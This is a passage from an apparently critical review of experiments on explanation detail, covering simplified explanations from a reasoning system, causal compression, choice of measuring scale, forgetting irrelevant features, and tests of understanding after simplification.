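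The first simplifying rule, *flatten logic*, removes restatements and steps that only join facts together with "and". Lines 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 disappear, leaving four sentences and the footnote. *Flatten rules* then removes the inference rule, which here is the footnote. Finally, *filter knowledge* removes background facts that seem less relevant, such as line 5. That leaves:

"The Maritime Authority indicated that the *Sea Witch* was emitting a false identity number. An aerial patrol saw the ship in the Norfolk Island Offshore Fishery. It follows that the ship was probably fishing illegally."

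(Participants saw only the full trace and the first simplification of this example. The two shorter versions apply the other rules as Blom and colleagues define them.)

The "flatten logic" rule makes the explanation much shorter but hardly any more abstract by the entailment test, because a reader who trusts the two reports can work out all the removed lines from lines 1, 3 and 5. The other two rules remove information that readers can't work out from the remaining lines. Blom and colleagues want readers to be able to reach the same conclusion from every version, but readers of the shortest version can do so only if they already know that the fishery is a controlled zone and that a false number there is suspicious.

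The rules draw on decades of work on making formal proofs readable. One earlier method that Blom and colleagues review also expands the steps people find hard, whereas their own rules only remove things.

### The design

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded those who gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly or slowly, which left 111. Each person played an analyst who had to tell a team when the system reached an important conclusion. Participants were given 30 minutes to rate six pairs of explanations.

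Every page showed a prediction and two explanations of it, with the simpler one always first. A smaller study with 35 other people had found that the order didn't affect the preference for complexity. Participants rated both explanations on the five satisfaction statements. They also said whether the fuller one contained any helpful information that the simpler one lacked, and why.

The study compared five versions, the full trace and four simplifications of it:

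- the *flattened* trace, after flatten logic
- the *no-rules* version, after flatten logic and flatten rules
- the *no-background* version, after flatten logic and filter knowledge
- the *shortest* version, after all three rules

These gave nine comparisons, each with two pages. Blom and colleagues describe the 18 pages as 18 scenarios, 11 maritime and 7 about weather. However, their appendix lists 8 maritime pages and 10 about weather and other natural events, and some events, including a blizzard and a volcanic eruption, appear on two pages.

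### The ratings

The table gives the average ratings for two of the five statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. In each cell, the fuller version comes first. The last two columns count how many of the five statements produced a difference with a p-value below 0.05 or 0.1. (A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if people had no real preference.)

| Fuller and simpler version | "Sufficient detail" | "Satisfying" | Below 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
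|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, flattened | 5.89, 5.51 | 5.14, 5.57 | 2 | 2 |
| Full, no-rules | 5.97, 4.86 | 5.24, 4.92 | 4 | 5 |
| Full, no-background | 6.45, 5.12 | 5.82, 4.94 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattened, no-rules | 5.97, 5.41 | 5.74, 5.09 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattened, no-background | 6.26, 5.91 | 5.71, 5.77 | 0 | 3 |
| Flattened, shortest | 6.44, 5.05 | 6.24, 4.95 | 5 | 5 |
| No-background, no-rules | 5.72, 5.10 | 5.82, 5.00 | 0 | 3 |
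| No-background, shortest | 6.10, 4.85 | 6.23, 4.90 | 5 | 5 |
| No-rules, shortest | 5.98, 5.18 | 5.83, 5.05 | 5 | 5 |

The fuller version had the higher average in 42 of the 45 tests. In the other three, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The averages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because each row used different events and a different pair of versions. For example, the flattened trace scored 5.51 for detail when people rated it alongside the full trace, but 6.44 when they rated it alongside the shortest version.

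Five people with a defence background each rated six maritime pages. They also mostly preferred the fuller versions, usually by a point or two, but five people are too few for a statistical test.

### Rules that tie the facts together

People valued the inference rules most consistently. Ratings were lower on all five statements when Blom and colleagues removed the rules from the flattened trace, and many participants wrote that the rules helped them connect the facts. One of the defence experts pointed out that a ship can count as fishing illegally without catching any fish. Under the system's definition, transferring cargo to another vessel at sea without permission to transfer fish is enough, and nobody could guess that from the ship's position. Blom and colleagues conclude that *coherence*, meaning how well the causes in an explanation link together, matters more than the number of causes.

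The design may exaggerate the effect. On several pages, the version without rules also left out the last sentence, which began "It follows that". In the example about fog, the simpler version ends after the forecast of clear skies, moist air and light winds. One participant called it "disjointed without explaining what the information is leading up to". The missing sentence only repeated the prediction at the top of the page, but people may have rated the explanation lower because it seemed unfinished.

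The rules also appeared in footnotes rather than in the main text. Blom and colleagues say that most of the experts used them to confirm what they already thought was obvious. Readers can skip footnotes they don't need, so the result supports making the rules available but doesn't show that people want to read them in the middle of an explanation.

### Background facts and common sense

Participants disagreed about background facts. In an explanation of why a heatwave was coming, the fuller version added that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which one participant called "common sense level information". In the comparison that included this page, about 75 percent said the fuller version added nothing helpful. But when filter knowledge removed the forecast of high humidity from a warning about asthma attacks during thunderstorms, participants wished it had been kept. One explained that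 humidity, lightning and pollen together made the risk understandable.

It is odd that the same rule removed both facts. The humidity forecast comes from the weather bureau and isn't general knowledge, so it doesn't fit the study's definition of background knowledge. Removing facts that the particular reader already knows would be safer, though a system would first have to find out what those are.

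The ratings don't support Blom and colleagues' conclusion that people rated explanations lower for including common sense, which they contrast with Bechlivanidis and colleagues' finding that people often tolerate irrelevant detail. In the heatwave comparison, the version with the extra facts scored higher on four of the five statements and only 0.06 points lower on the fifth, although people complained about the obvious facts in their comments.

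### No gain from the last layer

The evidence on the most complex explanation, the full trace, shows the same gap between comments and ratings. Blom and colleagues conclude that it "was not well received" from a comparison with the flattened trace. According to the text, the ratings of the two did not differ significantly, but 65 percent of participants said that the full trace added nothing. Many participants and the experts called it repetitive.

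People did not rate a simpler version significantly higher than the full trace in any of the 45 tests, as they should have if they had rejected the full trace. They rated the full trace well above both the no-rules and the no-background versions, although it was just as repetitive in those comparisons. A full trace also had the highest average in the table, 6.45 for sufficient detail. So people preferred a repetitive explanation to a tidy one that left out something they needed. When the versions differed only in repetition, the repetition brought little or no benefit.

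There are some signs that participants disliked the full trace, however. In all three of its comparisons, it scored at least 0.6 points lower on satisfaction than on sufficient detail. Its satisfaction ratings were also more spread out than those of the flattened trace when the two were compared. The test statistic implies that participants who found one of these two versions more satisfying split 12 to 10, so the full trace's lower average must come from a few people who rated it much lower. They may resemble the "explanation foes" who dislike detailed accounts of products, but nobody asked the participants whether they generally dislike detailed explanations.

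Even clear evidence that readers disliked the full trace would have little bearing on moderate abstraction, because the full trace repeats facts from the flattened one rather than describing the causes in more detail or adding new causes. A reader can reject "the fishery is an exclusive economic zone, so the fishery is an exclusive economic zone" and still want every fact in the file. The study did not test an explanation with too much relevant information, such as one that gives the ship's complete track or the data behind the rule about false numbers.

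### The significance threshold

Blom and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05, but they didn't apply it consistently. They describe a p-value of 0.08 as showing no significant difference. They also report no significant difference between the flattened and no-background versions, or between the no-background and no-rules versions, although each comparison has three p-values below 0.1.

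Most of their text makes sense if the threshold was really 0.05. They report that the fuller version did significantly better on all five statements in 10 of 18 pairs. The appendix has only nine comparisons, five of which reach 0.05 on every statement. Counting both pages for each comparison gives 10 out of 18. A threshold of 0.1 would add a sixth comparison and raise the count to 12 out of 18.

The comparison between the full and flattened traces doesn't fit either threshold. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.018 for both "sufficient detail" and "complete", and the full trace was rated higher on both. For "sufficient detail", the test statistic implies that 14 people scored the full trace higher, 4 scored it lower, and the rest scored both the same.

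These two results are weak evidence of a real preference, because 45 tests with a threshold of 0.1 would produce four or five false positives on average even if nobody preferred anything. A stricter approach is to adjust the p-values for the number of tests. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a study of how a robot should explain its movements, the p-value for sufficient detail was 0.019 before this adjustment and 0.058 after. The results with p-values of 0.018 would probably also lose significance after an adjustment for 45 tests. Most of the other results in favour of fuller versions would remain significant, since their p-values are below 0.001.

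The groups were also small. Blom and colleagues report that 33 to 39 people rated each pair, and a study with so few raters can easily miss a moderate preference in either direction. Even these figures are somewhat doubtful. If 111 people rated six pages each, there should be about 74 ratings for each of the nine comparisons and about 37 for each page. The reported numbers fit single pages, although Blom and colleagues say they combined the two pages for each comparison.

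### A scale that can't register too much detail

The five statements come from a questionnaire that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. An early draft also included the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". This was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the experts who reviewed the draft found it confusing. As a result, people can use the scale to report that an explanation has too little detail, but have no direct way to report that it has too much.

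The final questionnaire has eight statements. Blom and colleagues left out the ones about whether the explanation tells people how to use the system, serves their goals and shows how accurate the system is. They also changed the statement about trust. In the original, people rate whether an explanation lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to, but in the new version they rate whether the explanation is trustworthy. A long, official-sounding explanation could score well on the new statement without helping anyone judge when to trust the system.

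*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used a better measure for this purpose, a complexity rating from −2 ("too simple") to +2 ("too complex"), with 0 as the ideal. Explanations rated highly satisfying clustered near 0, and those rated less satisfying were more often near the extremes. This would be expected if people want a middle level, but it is also close to true by definition, since someone who calls an explanation too complex is already expressing dissatisfaction. The scale would be more informative in a study like Blom and colleagues', where the researchers control how much each version contains.

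The wording of the question may matter too. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports a small study of software that explains logical conclusions. When asked which of two proofs was easier to understand, 60 percent of participants chose a condensed proof and 10 percent a detailed one, while the rest saw no difference. Asking which explanation is easier encourages people to rate longer explanations lower, unlike asking which is more complete.

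### An analyst with nothing to decide

Participants were told to imagine making a critical decision but never had to make one. Nobody checked whether they could spot a wrong prediction or would have sent a patrol boat after the right ship. Blom and colleagues recommend a study in which people have to rely on the explanations. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, have since tested how accurately people apply what they learn from simplified logical explanations.

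Reading time would also matter in a real task. In the *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* study, people who received no explanations could make their moves faster and with fewer interruptions than people who received them. An analyst with forty alerts to check in a morning might prefer to skip five of the nine lines about the *Sea Witch*, even after rating the full trace a six for completeness.

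## Experiments in which people choose their own level of detail

Some experiments examine the level of detail people settle on when they summarise evidence, choose a measuring scale or learn to predict what a machine will do. In a rating study, by contrast, the researcher decides how much detail each explanation gives and the participant rates it.

Kinney and Lombrozo offer the most developed theory of this choice. They treat a person's understanding of a situation as a causal model, a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. A person can *compress* the model by merging values of a variable, such as naps of different lengths, or by dropping a variable. According to the theory, people prefer a model that is as compressed as possible without losing information that matters to a decision they face.

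### How much information is lost

To say how much information a compressed model loses, Kinney and Lombrozo define *causal mutual information*, the average amount that setting a cause tells someone about its effect. For a cause *C* and an effect *E*, it is:

CMI(*C*, *E*) = the sum, over every value *c* of the cause and *e* of the effect, of *q*(*c*) × P(*e* | do(*c*)) × log₂[P(*e* | do(*c*)) ÷ P(*e*)]

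Here "do(*c*)" means that an intervention sets the cause to *c*, *q*(*c*) is the probability of that setting, and P(*e*) is the overall probability of the effect. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the setting of the cause never changes the probability of the effect, the result is 0.

Suppose a lamp has four equally likely levels, and a plant under it either grows or doesn't. From the dimmest level to the brightest, the plant's chances of growing are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it grows half the time overall. Once we know the level, an outcome that had a probability of 0.5 becomes certain, so each level provides log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit, and the average is 1 bit. If we merge the two dimmer levels into "dim" and the two brighter ones into "bright", the chances are 0 and 1, and the average is still 1 bit.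 The merger loses no information about whether the plant grows, just as calling the pigeon's target "red" instead of naming its exact shade loses no information about whether the pigeon pecks.

Now suppose the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The dimmest and brightest levels still provide 1 bit each. The second and third levels each provide 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.28 bits, so the average is about 0.64 bits. Merging the four levels into "dim" and "bright" changes the chances to 0.1 and 0.9 and lowers the average to about 0.53 bits, a loss of about 0.11 bits.

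Whether the lost information matters depends on the decision. Suppose a gardener checks the lamp and then decides whether to put a seedling under it, gaining 1 point if the seedling grows and losing 1 point if it dies. If the gardener can distinguish all four levels, they use the lamp only at the two brighter ones, where the expected scores are 0.6 and 1, and score 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4 points. If they know only whether the lamp is "dim" or "bright", they use it when it is bright, which is half the time, and expect 0.8 points when they do. The average is still 0.4, so losing the 0.11 bits doesn't lower the gardener's expected score.

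If the seedling is rare and losing it takes away 5 points, the gardener should use the lamp only at its brightest level, for an average of 0.25 points. Someone who knows only that the lamp is "bright" will still use it, because a 90 percent chance of success is good enough, but will average 0.2. The lost information is now worth 0.05 points. Kinney and Lombrozo define the *value of lost information* as this drop in expected payoff for someone who makes the best choice each model allows. They also show that if a person's only goal is to predict the effect, and the predictions are scored with a logarithmic rule, this value equals the number of bits lost.

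The same calculation applies to dropping a variable. If the plant's growth also depends a little on the soil, we can compare the bits of information that light alone provides about growth with the bits that light and soil provide together. Merging values affects a claim's proportionality, and dropping a variable affects its stability. Philosophers had treated these as separate virtues, but here both are measured by how little information a compression loses.

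In this theory, people compress as far as the decision allows, rather than to a middle level as such. For the first plant, that leaves two light levels, and someone who has no plants doesn't think about the lamp at all.

### Blue wings

In Kinney and Lombrozo's first experiment, 450 people read a report about an invented insect, mushroom or rock. The insect report described larvae of the Bricofly, grown in tanks that were warm or cold and humid or dry. In cold tanks, 1 percent of larvae developed blue wings. In warm, dry tanks, 70 percent did. In warm, humid tanks, 70, 85 or 98 percent did, depending on the version of the report.

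Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary of the report, from −3 to 3. The shorter claim was that raising larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings, and the longer one was that raising them in a warm, humid tank does. The word "humid" adds nothing useful when humidity makes no difference, but the shorter claim leaves out an important factor when humidity makes a large difference.

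The shorter claim might have looked redundant beside the longer one, so in a second experiment 483 people rated the shorter claim before seeing the longer one. This experiment also used a lower figure for warm, dry tanks, 55 percent. The table shows how many people rated the shorter claim higher than the longer one.

| Blue wings in warm, humid and warm, dry tanks | Bits lost by omitting humidity | Preferred the shorter claim |
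|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85%, 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98%, 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 55%, 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85%, 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98%, 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

The pattern fits the theory. In both experiments, the shorter claim had the higher average rating when humidity made no difference, and this advantage disappeared as humidity mattered more. In the last row, omitting humidity loses as much information as merging the second plant's light levels, and almost nobody preferred to omit it.

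But the preference for compression is mild. Even when "humid" added nothing, more than 60 percent of people either rated the two claims equally or preferred the longer one. Bechlivanidis and colleagues likewise found a small and unreliable penalty for irrelevant details, such as the name of the bar where Michael had been drinking.

A third experiment, with 458 people, tested a rival explanation, that people prefer claims citing a cause with a big effect on the outcome. The first two experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because as humidity comes to matter more, the longer claim also gains on the shorter one by that measure. Kinney and Lombrozo therefore wrote two sets of results in which the longer claim gained by the same amount, but the shorter claim lost information in only one set. People preferred the longer claim in that set and the shorter claim in the other, as the theory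 predicts and the rival explanation doesn't.

### Headache pills

Unlike these participants, the 372 people in the fourth experiment had to make a decision, though only in a story. Some of them had to stock a pharmacy. Medicines with the ingredient Type-1 Reptol had reduced headaches in 85 or 98 percent of patients and medicines with Type-2 Reptol in 70 percent, while a rival ingredient hardly ever worked. The manager wanted to stock any medicine that helped at least 50 percent of patients, or in another version at least 80 percent. Both types of Reptol meet the 50 percent threshold, so the difference between them doesn't affect that decision, but only Type-1 meets the 80 percent threshold.

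Participants then rated claims for a summary to give a colleague. With the 80 percent threshold, they rated "Type-1 Reptol causes reductions in the severity of headaches" well above the same claim about Reptol in general. With the 50 percent threshold they rated the two about equally, even though the general claim still lost information about how well each type worked. (More people failed the comprehension checks than passed them, but Kinney and Lombrozo got similar results when they put everyone back in.)

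This is good evidence that people judge an omission by whether it affects a decision, but weaker evidence that they dislike surplus detail. The threshold mainly changed the ratings of the general claim. People rated that claim higher when nobody needed the distinction it left out, but they rated the specific claim about the same either way.

### Notes to oneself

People who write a summary for a colleague may just be following a conversational rule proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Kinney and Lombrozo think this is compatible with their theory, but they also want the theory to describe how people represent causes in their own minds. Their last two experiments therefore moved away from advice to others.

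In the fifth experiment, 400 people saw similar data and made the same kind of decision, then wrote a few sentences about what they had learned without the data in front of them. People were more likely to write that Reptol works regardless of type when both types had met the threshold, and more likely to distinguish between the types or name the better one when only one had. The size of the gap between the two types had no detectable effect.

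The increase was in statements such as "Reptol of either type is effective". Statements that Reptol works, with no mention of types, didn't become significantly more common. Someone who writes "of either type" has kept the distinction and added that it doesn't matter, which is more than they need to remember according to the theory.

In the sixth experiment, 202 people played a role-playing game in which they saw the healing strengths of three mushrooms and two flowers and learned that they wouldn't see the figures again. They could spend some of their 1,000 gold coins on one of two note cards. One card noted only that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. The short card cost 100 coins, and the full ranking cost either 100 or 120.

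When both options cost the same, a large majority chose the full ranking. At 120 coins, many switched to the short card. They were more likely to switch if they had seen mushrooms of nearly equal strength (82, 81 and 80) than if they had seen very unequal ones (99, 81 and 63). In another version of the experiment, price again affected the choice, but the amount of information lost did not.

According to the theory, people prefer compression when everything else is equal. A choice between two cards at the same price seems a fair approximation of that condition, yet people chose the more detailed card. Kinney and Lombrozo could reasonably answer that everything else wasn't equal, because the ranking might have been useful later in the game. But the same applies to most real explanations, since people seldom know in advance which details they will need. The five ranks were also written on the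 card, so people didn't have to make the effort to remember them.

### What an omission reveals about the speaker

If people include only the distinctions they care about, a listener can infer what matters to them from the distinctions they include. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) illustrate this in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* with made-up figures on how many students in a school district pass a mathematics test. In schools with few recent immigrants, 60 percent of students pass if the school is mostly white and 45 percent if it isn't. In schools with many recent immigrants, the figures are 25 and 10 percent.

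One teacher says that attending a school with few recent immigrants improves performance in mathematics. Another says that attending a majority-white school with few recent immigrants does. (The figures are compatible with either claim, though they are only correlations.) If a teacher considers a school adequate when at least 30 percent of its students pass, the racial make-up of the schools with few immigrants is irrelevant, because the majority-white schools and the others all meet that standard. Racial make-up matters to a teacher whose standard is 50 percent, because only the majority-white ones meet it. A listener who knows the figures can therefore guess that the first teacher has the lower standard.

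The inference works in other directions too. Someone who knows the teacher's standard can predict the claim from the figures, or guess at the figures from the claim. For example, if a teacher with the 50 percent standard mentions only immigration, then presumably all the schools with few immigrants pass that mark. In four experiments on social categories with 1,323 people, participants' judgements were consistent with these predictions.

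An explainer who shortens an answer to save the reader's time may therefore imply, without meaning to, that the omitted details don't matter. If an electrician says only that the heater and the kettle can't run together, the householder may conclude that the heater's setting is irrelevant, even though the electrician may have left it out because nobody asked. Harding and colleagues described the opposite mistake, in which a listener who hears "scarlet" assumes that crimson wouldn't have worked.

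### Choosing a scale to measure with

Participants in the Bricofly and Reptol experiments mostly chose between two levels of detail. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people choose the middle level by offering three. Its 70 participants played an alchemy game in which each flask had a temperature, a colour and a weight, and changing a property of one flask could change properties of others. They had up to 20 steps to work out the connections, then had to use them to reach goals such as bringing the weight of flask B to level 3. They did this four times with overlapping sets of flasks.

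At every step, participants first chose how finely to observe the results. Each property had 16 underlying values. The coarse scale reported "low" or "high", the medium scale had four levels and the fine scale had eight. People chose medium on 43 percent of decisions, fine on 38 percent and coarse on 19 percent. Between the first task and the last, the share of medium choices rose from 35 to 46 percent and the share of coarse choices fell from 25 to 17 percent, while use of the fine scale didn't change reliably.

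People who used the medium scale more reached more of their goals (a correlation of 0.24) and took fewer steps to reach them. People who used the fine scale more reached fewer goals and took more steps.

Dai and colleagues built the task so that the middle scale would be a good choice, so the result supports the thesis about a middle level less than it first appears to. They made finer observations noisier, so the fine scale offered more levels but less reliable readings, while the coarse scale was too crude for the goals. In many real explanations, a more exact figure is no less reliable than a rounded one. The fuse in the kitchen did carry 25 amperes, so giving that figure adds no noise.

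Dai and colleagues also ran simulated learners on a similar task and varied the noise. The best scale for working out the connections changed with the noise, and the fine scale was best when it gave the cleanest readings. So the result from human participants shows that people can move towards the level that a task rewards, which in their task happened to be the middle one.

Dai and colleagues rightly present the link with success as a correlation. Across each person's four tasks, using the medium scale more than usual did not reliably go with reaching more goals than usual. People who are good at such puzzles may choose sensible scales but reach their goals for other reasons. Habit also mattered a good deal, since participants stayed with the scale they had just used on 67 percent of steps.

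Dai and colleagues think people choose a level of detail based on how much it expands what they can model and plan for, a quantity they call representational empowerment. In their main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of scale better than the alternatives did. But this advantage wasn't robust. Across twelve variations of their assumptions about how participants updated their beliefs, the typical improvement over a model based on habit and personal preference was close to zero.

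No single level of detail seems to be right, even for one person on one task. When participants went back to a property they had already tested, they switched to a coarser scale more often than to a finer one (557 times versus 430). They seem to have wanted detail while finding out how things worked and less afterwards.

### Simplified maps

People simplify when they plan a route, even if no one gives them a set of levels of detail to choose from. *Constructing causal stories* summarises work on this by Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. People planning a way through a maze represented the obstacles that mattered to their route in fine detail and the rest only coarsely. When asked later, they remembered the locations of obstacles that had affected the planned route better than those of other obstacles.

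That mental representation resembles a moderately abstract explanation, since it includes the difference-makers and little else. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' falling-ball experiment, in which people remembered obstacles that deflected the ball without changing where it ended up. The results might differ because someone planning a route can ignore most of a maze, while someone following a ball has to account for whatever it hits.

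### What people forget once they have a rule

*Constructing causal stories* (September 2026) examines in more depth what people lose when they simplify. In each of its three experiments, participants first learn to predict an outcome and earn a bonus for correct answers. Then they unexpectedly get a different question, which requires details they had no reason to keep.

In the first experiment, 482 people watched a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Each object was a black or white cube or cylinder. For some participants only shape mattered, so every cube was a blicket whatever its colour, and for others only colour mattered. In the main versions people made 16 predictions, and by the fifth more than 80 percent were getting them right. They then got the surprise question, in which they had to pick the object they had just seen from four pictures.

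Only 45 percent chose correctly. Another 30 percent chose the object that differed only in the irrelevant feature, such as a white cube when they had just seen a black one, and about 25 percent chose one of the other two pictures. People were therefore more likely to forget the colour than the shape when shape mattered, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance in one of the two main versions.

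People with less practice remembered more. Another group made only two predictions before the surprise question, too few to learn the rule. When the last object was a blicket, 75 percent of them identified it, compared with about half of those who had made 16 predictions. Their mistakes also didn't tend to preserve the relevant feature.

Forgetting may be only part of the explanation. After 16 trials, people had seen many objects that fit the rule and may have been recalling an earlier one. They may also have remembered whether they had just predicted "on" or "off" and chosen a picture that matched that prediction.

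The second experiment used short videos of a cube sliding down a ramp and stopping at one of four positions, with a finish line between the second and the third. Both the cube and the ramp affected how far the cube slid, but for many participants the cube's colour alone determined whether it crossed the line. The 359 participants practised predicting whether the cube would cross. They then got surprise questions about exactly where it would stop. Remembering their last answer helped little, because the questions covered every cube on every ramp.

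Participants rarely put a cube on the wrong side of the line, but they often got its position within that side wrong. In the main version, they gave the right position 64 percent of the time when it was next to the line and 52 percent when it was farther away, although they had seen every combination four times. They seemed to have reduced the four positions to two categories, "crossed" and "didn't cross".

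Moving the finish line changed which positions people confused. When the line was between the third and fourth positions, people who misplaced a cube that had stopped at the second now put it at the third more often than at the first. The videos were essentially the same, so the difference must come from what people had been trying to predict.

The researchers expected people with only four practice trials not to show this pattern, but they showed a weaker form of it. The researchers also expected that, when the line was moved, people who misplaced a cube from the third position would choose the second position, which was on the same side of the line, more often than the fourth. The results were in that direction but too uncertain to confirm the prediction.

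### Stories that decide the next prediction

People could make all of these errors without understanding anything about ramps, just by learning that red cubes cross and black ones don't. The third experiment tested whether people learn more than that. Its 239 participants saw no videos, only a picture of the cube at the start and another of where it ended up. The ramp sloped down towards the finish line for half of them and faced the other way for the rest. The cube ended up on the finish-line side in both cases, and nobody told the participants how it got there.

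If a ramp faces the finish line, a cube on it has presumably slid down. A cube that ends up beyond the high side of a ramp needs a different explanation. Something hidden may push cubes towards the line, or the ramp itself may launch them upwards. These explanations lead to different predictions only when someone turns the ramp round, because a pushed cube would still move towards the line, while a launched cube would go the other way.

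The researchers turned the ramp round and asked where the cubes would go. Of the 120 people who had trained with the ordinary ramp, 95 answered every question as though cubes slide downhill. Of the 119 who had trained with the reversed ramp, 45 answered as though the ramp launched the cubes, 27 as though something pushed them towards the line, and only 7 as though they slid downhill. The other 40 did not consistently follow any one explanation.

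The researchers compared two mathematical models of these answers. The first infers a causal story and then fills in the properties that mattered for the original task, while the second only links features of the first picture to features of the second. They fit about equally well (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96), though the first needed only 7 adjustable parameters and the second needed 16. Better evidence comes from a qualitative prediction of the second model, that turning the ramp round will simply mirror people's earlier answers. This held after the ordinary ramp, but after the reversed ramp people split between the two sides.

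The causal-story model is also limited because it selects from three stories that the researchers wrote, and it doesn't explain how people come up with the idea of a launching ramp.

The third experiment also shows a drawback of simplifying. People who had learned that the cube's colour settled the outcome could say which of the two familiar cubes would go farther on a new grey ramp. When asked about new grey cubes on the two familiar ramps, they were split about evenly. The ramps had affected the distance on every practice trial without changing the answer, and people hadn't learned what effect the ramps had.

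The researchers acknowledge that their tasks reveal the drawbacks of simplifying more directly than any benefits. None of the experiments shows that people who simplified more learned faster or did better on a new problem. They plausibly would, because nobody can keep track of everything, and the researchers suggest testing whether simplifying leads to quicker decisions in complicated scenes. So far, the experiments are evidence that people simplify and that it hurts them when the question changes, but not that they simplify to the right degree.

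### From one's own model to someone else's explanation

Even if people discard irrelevant detail in their own thinking, an explainer shouldn't necessarily leave it out, for several reasons.

The people in these experiments saw the evidence before they simplified it. Someone stocking the pharmacy could see that both types of Reptol beat the threshold, and so could confidently ignore the difference between them. A person who asks for an explanation usually hasn't seen the evidence and has to trust that whoever shortened the answer knew what was safe to leave out. People can be willing to forget a detail and still want to hear it first, as those who took the full ranking of remedies at no extra cost apparently did.

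The explainer would also have to know what decision the explanation is for. Kinney and Lombrozo's participants had a manager who stated a threshold, and the people who watched the cubes knew that only the finish line counted. People who ask real questions seldom give that information. The householder who later wonders about the heater's 750-watt setting is in the same position as the participants who suddenly had to say exactly where a cube would stop. A written explanation has an advantage over memory here, because the reader can remember the simple version and look up the amperes when needed.

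Kinney and Lombrozo restrict their theory to general claims about what causes what, and say that explaining a single event is a different task with possibly different standards. This is how they reconcile their results with Bechlivanidis and colleagues' finding that people wanted to know exactly how much Michael had drunk. They may be right, but the restriction means that their theory supports leaving detail out of answers to "What makes fuses blow?" more than out of answers to "Why did my fuse blow?" A person who asks an AI system why it gave a particular answer is also asking about a single event.

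The importance of relevance to a decision does seem to carry over. In the pharmacy experiment, changing only what the manager wanted, while keeping the medicines the same, changed how people judged the same sentence. This suggests that explainers should, if they can, find out what the listener is deciding before worrying about length.

The reversed ramp suggests that an explainer should also include the mechanism. People simplified what they had seen, but they also added a mechanism that nobody had shown them, and different people added different ones. An explanation that gave only the difference-maker, "red cubes cross the line and black ones don't", would have been true and answered every practice question. It would also have left 45 people believing in a launching ramp and 27 in an invisible push, with opposite expectations about what happens when the ramp is turned round. One more sentence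 about how the cube crossed the line would have resolved the disagreement.

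## Tests of understanding after more or less detail

Someone who has read why one flower has a scent should be able to say which other flowers have one. Saribatur and colleagues used tests like this to find out whether people apply an explanation better after a computer has simplified it. Blom and colleagues had collected only ratings of their simplified explanations.

### Removing details and merging them

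Suppose a system classifies an invented kind of flower with three rules:

- A flower that lives in water needs water.
- A flower that lives in mud needs water.
- A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

It meets three flowers, all with spiky leaves. The first lives in water and has a large head, the second lives in mud and has a small head, and the third lives in sand and has a large head. Only the first has a scent.

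Two methods can simplify the explanation of that scent. *Removal* deletes a detail, here the spiky leaves, because all three flowers have them. *Clustering* merges details that lead to the same conclusion, so "lives in water" becomes "lives in water or mud". After both changes, the explanation is that the flower lives in water or mud and has a head larger than its leaves.

Saribatur and colleagues count details as irrelevant if removing or merging them makes no difference to the system's conclusions about a given set of cases, which they call χ. The condition is:

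m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)), for every case F in χ

Here P is the set of rules, F is the facts about one case, AS is the set of conclusions the system draws, and m is the simplification. On the left, the system reasons with the full rules and then simplifies its conclusions. On the right, it simplifies the rules and facts before reasoning. The simplification is safe if both sides give the same conclusions for every case.

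It is only safe for those cases. If a flower with smooth leaves grew in a pond, the full rules would give it no scent, but the simplified ones might. The spiky leaves are a difference-maker, because the first flower would have had no scent without them. Removal leaves them out because they don't vary, just as people explain a blown fuse without mentioning that the house has mains electricity. This differs from leaving out the exact shade of the pigeon's target, because the shade made no difference.

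Clustering is closer to what the philosophers recommend, but "water or mud" has the same form as "eggs or vodka", which Weatherson ranked below "eggs". Blanchard allows such lists when someone asks about a general pattern, which is what anyone classifying new flowers needs. The merged explanation also includes the fact that mud would do as well, which "lives in water" leaves out.

### Classifying new flowers, mushrooms and cacti

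Participants did three tasks, about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In each task, they studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group read the full explanations, and the other three groups read explanations simplified by removal, clustering or both.

Compared with full explanations, accuracy was significantly higher with clustering (p = 0.009) and with both clustering and removal (p = 0.016), but not with removal alone. The group with both changes also answered faster than the groups with full explanations or clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering helps people understand and that removal saves effort.

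The conclusion about removal depends on the combined group, because removal alone didn't make people significantly faster either. The size of the groups may explain this. Nineteen people got full explanations, 19 got clustering, 15 got removal and 44 got both. A comparison of 15 people with 19 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of removal.

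The accuracy results are also fragile, because the p-values seem to be uncorrected for the six comparisons that four groups allow. Multiplying them by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.054 and 0.096, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

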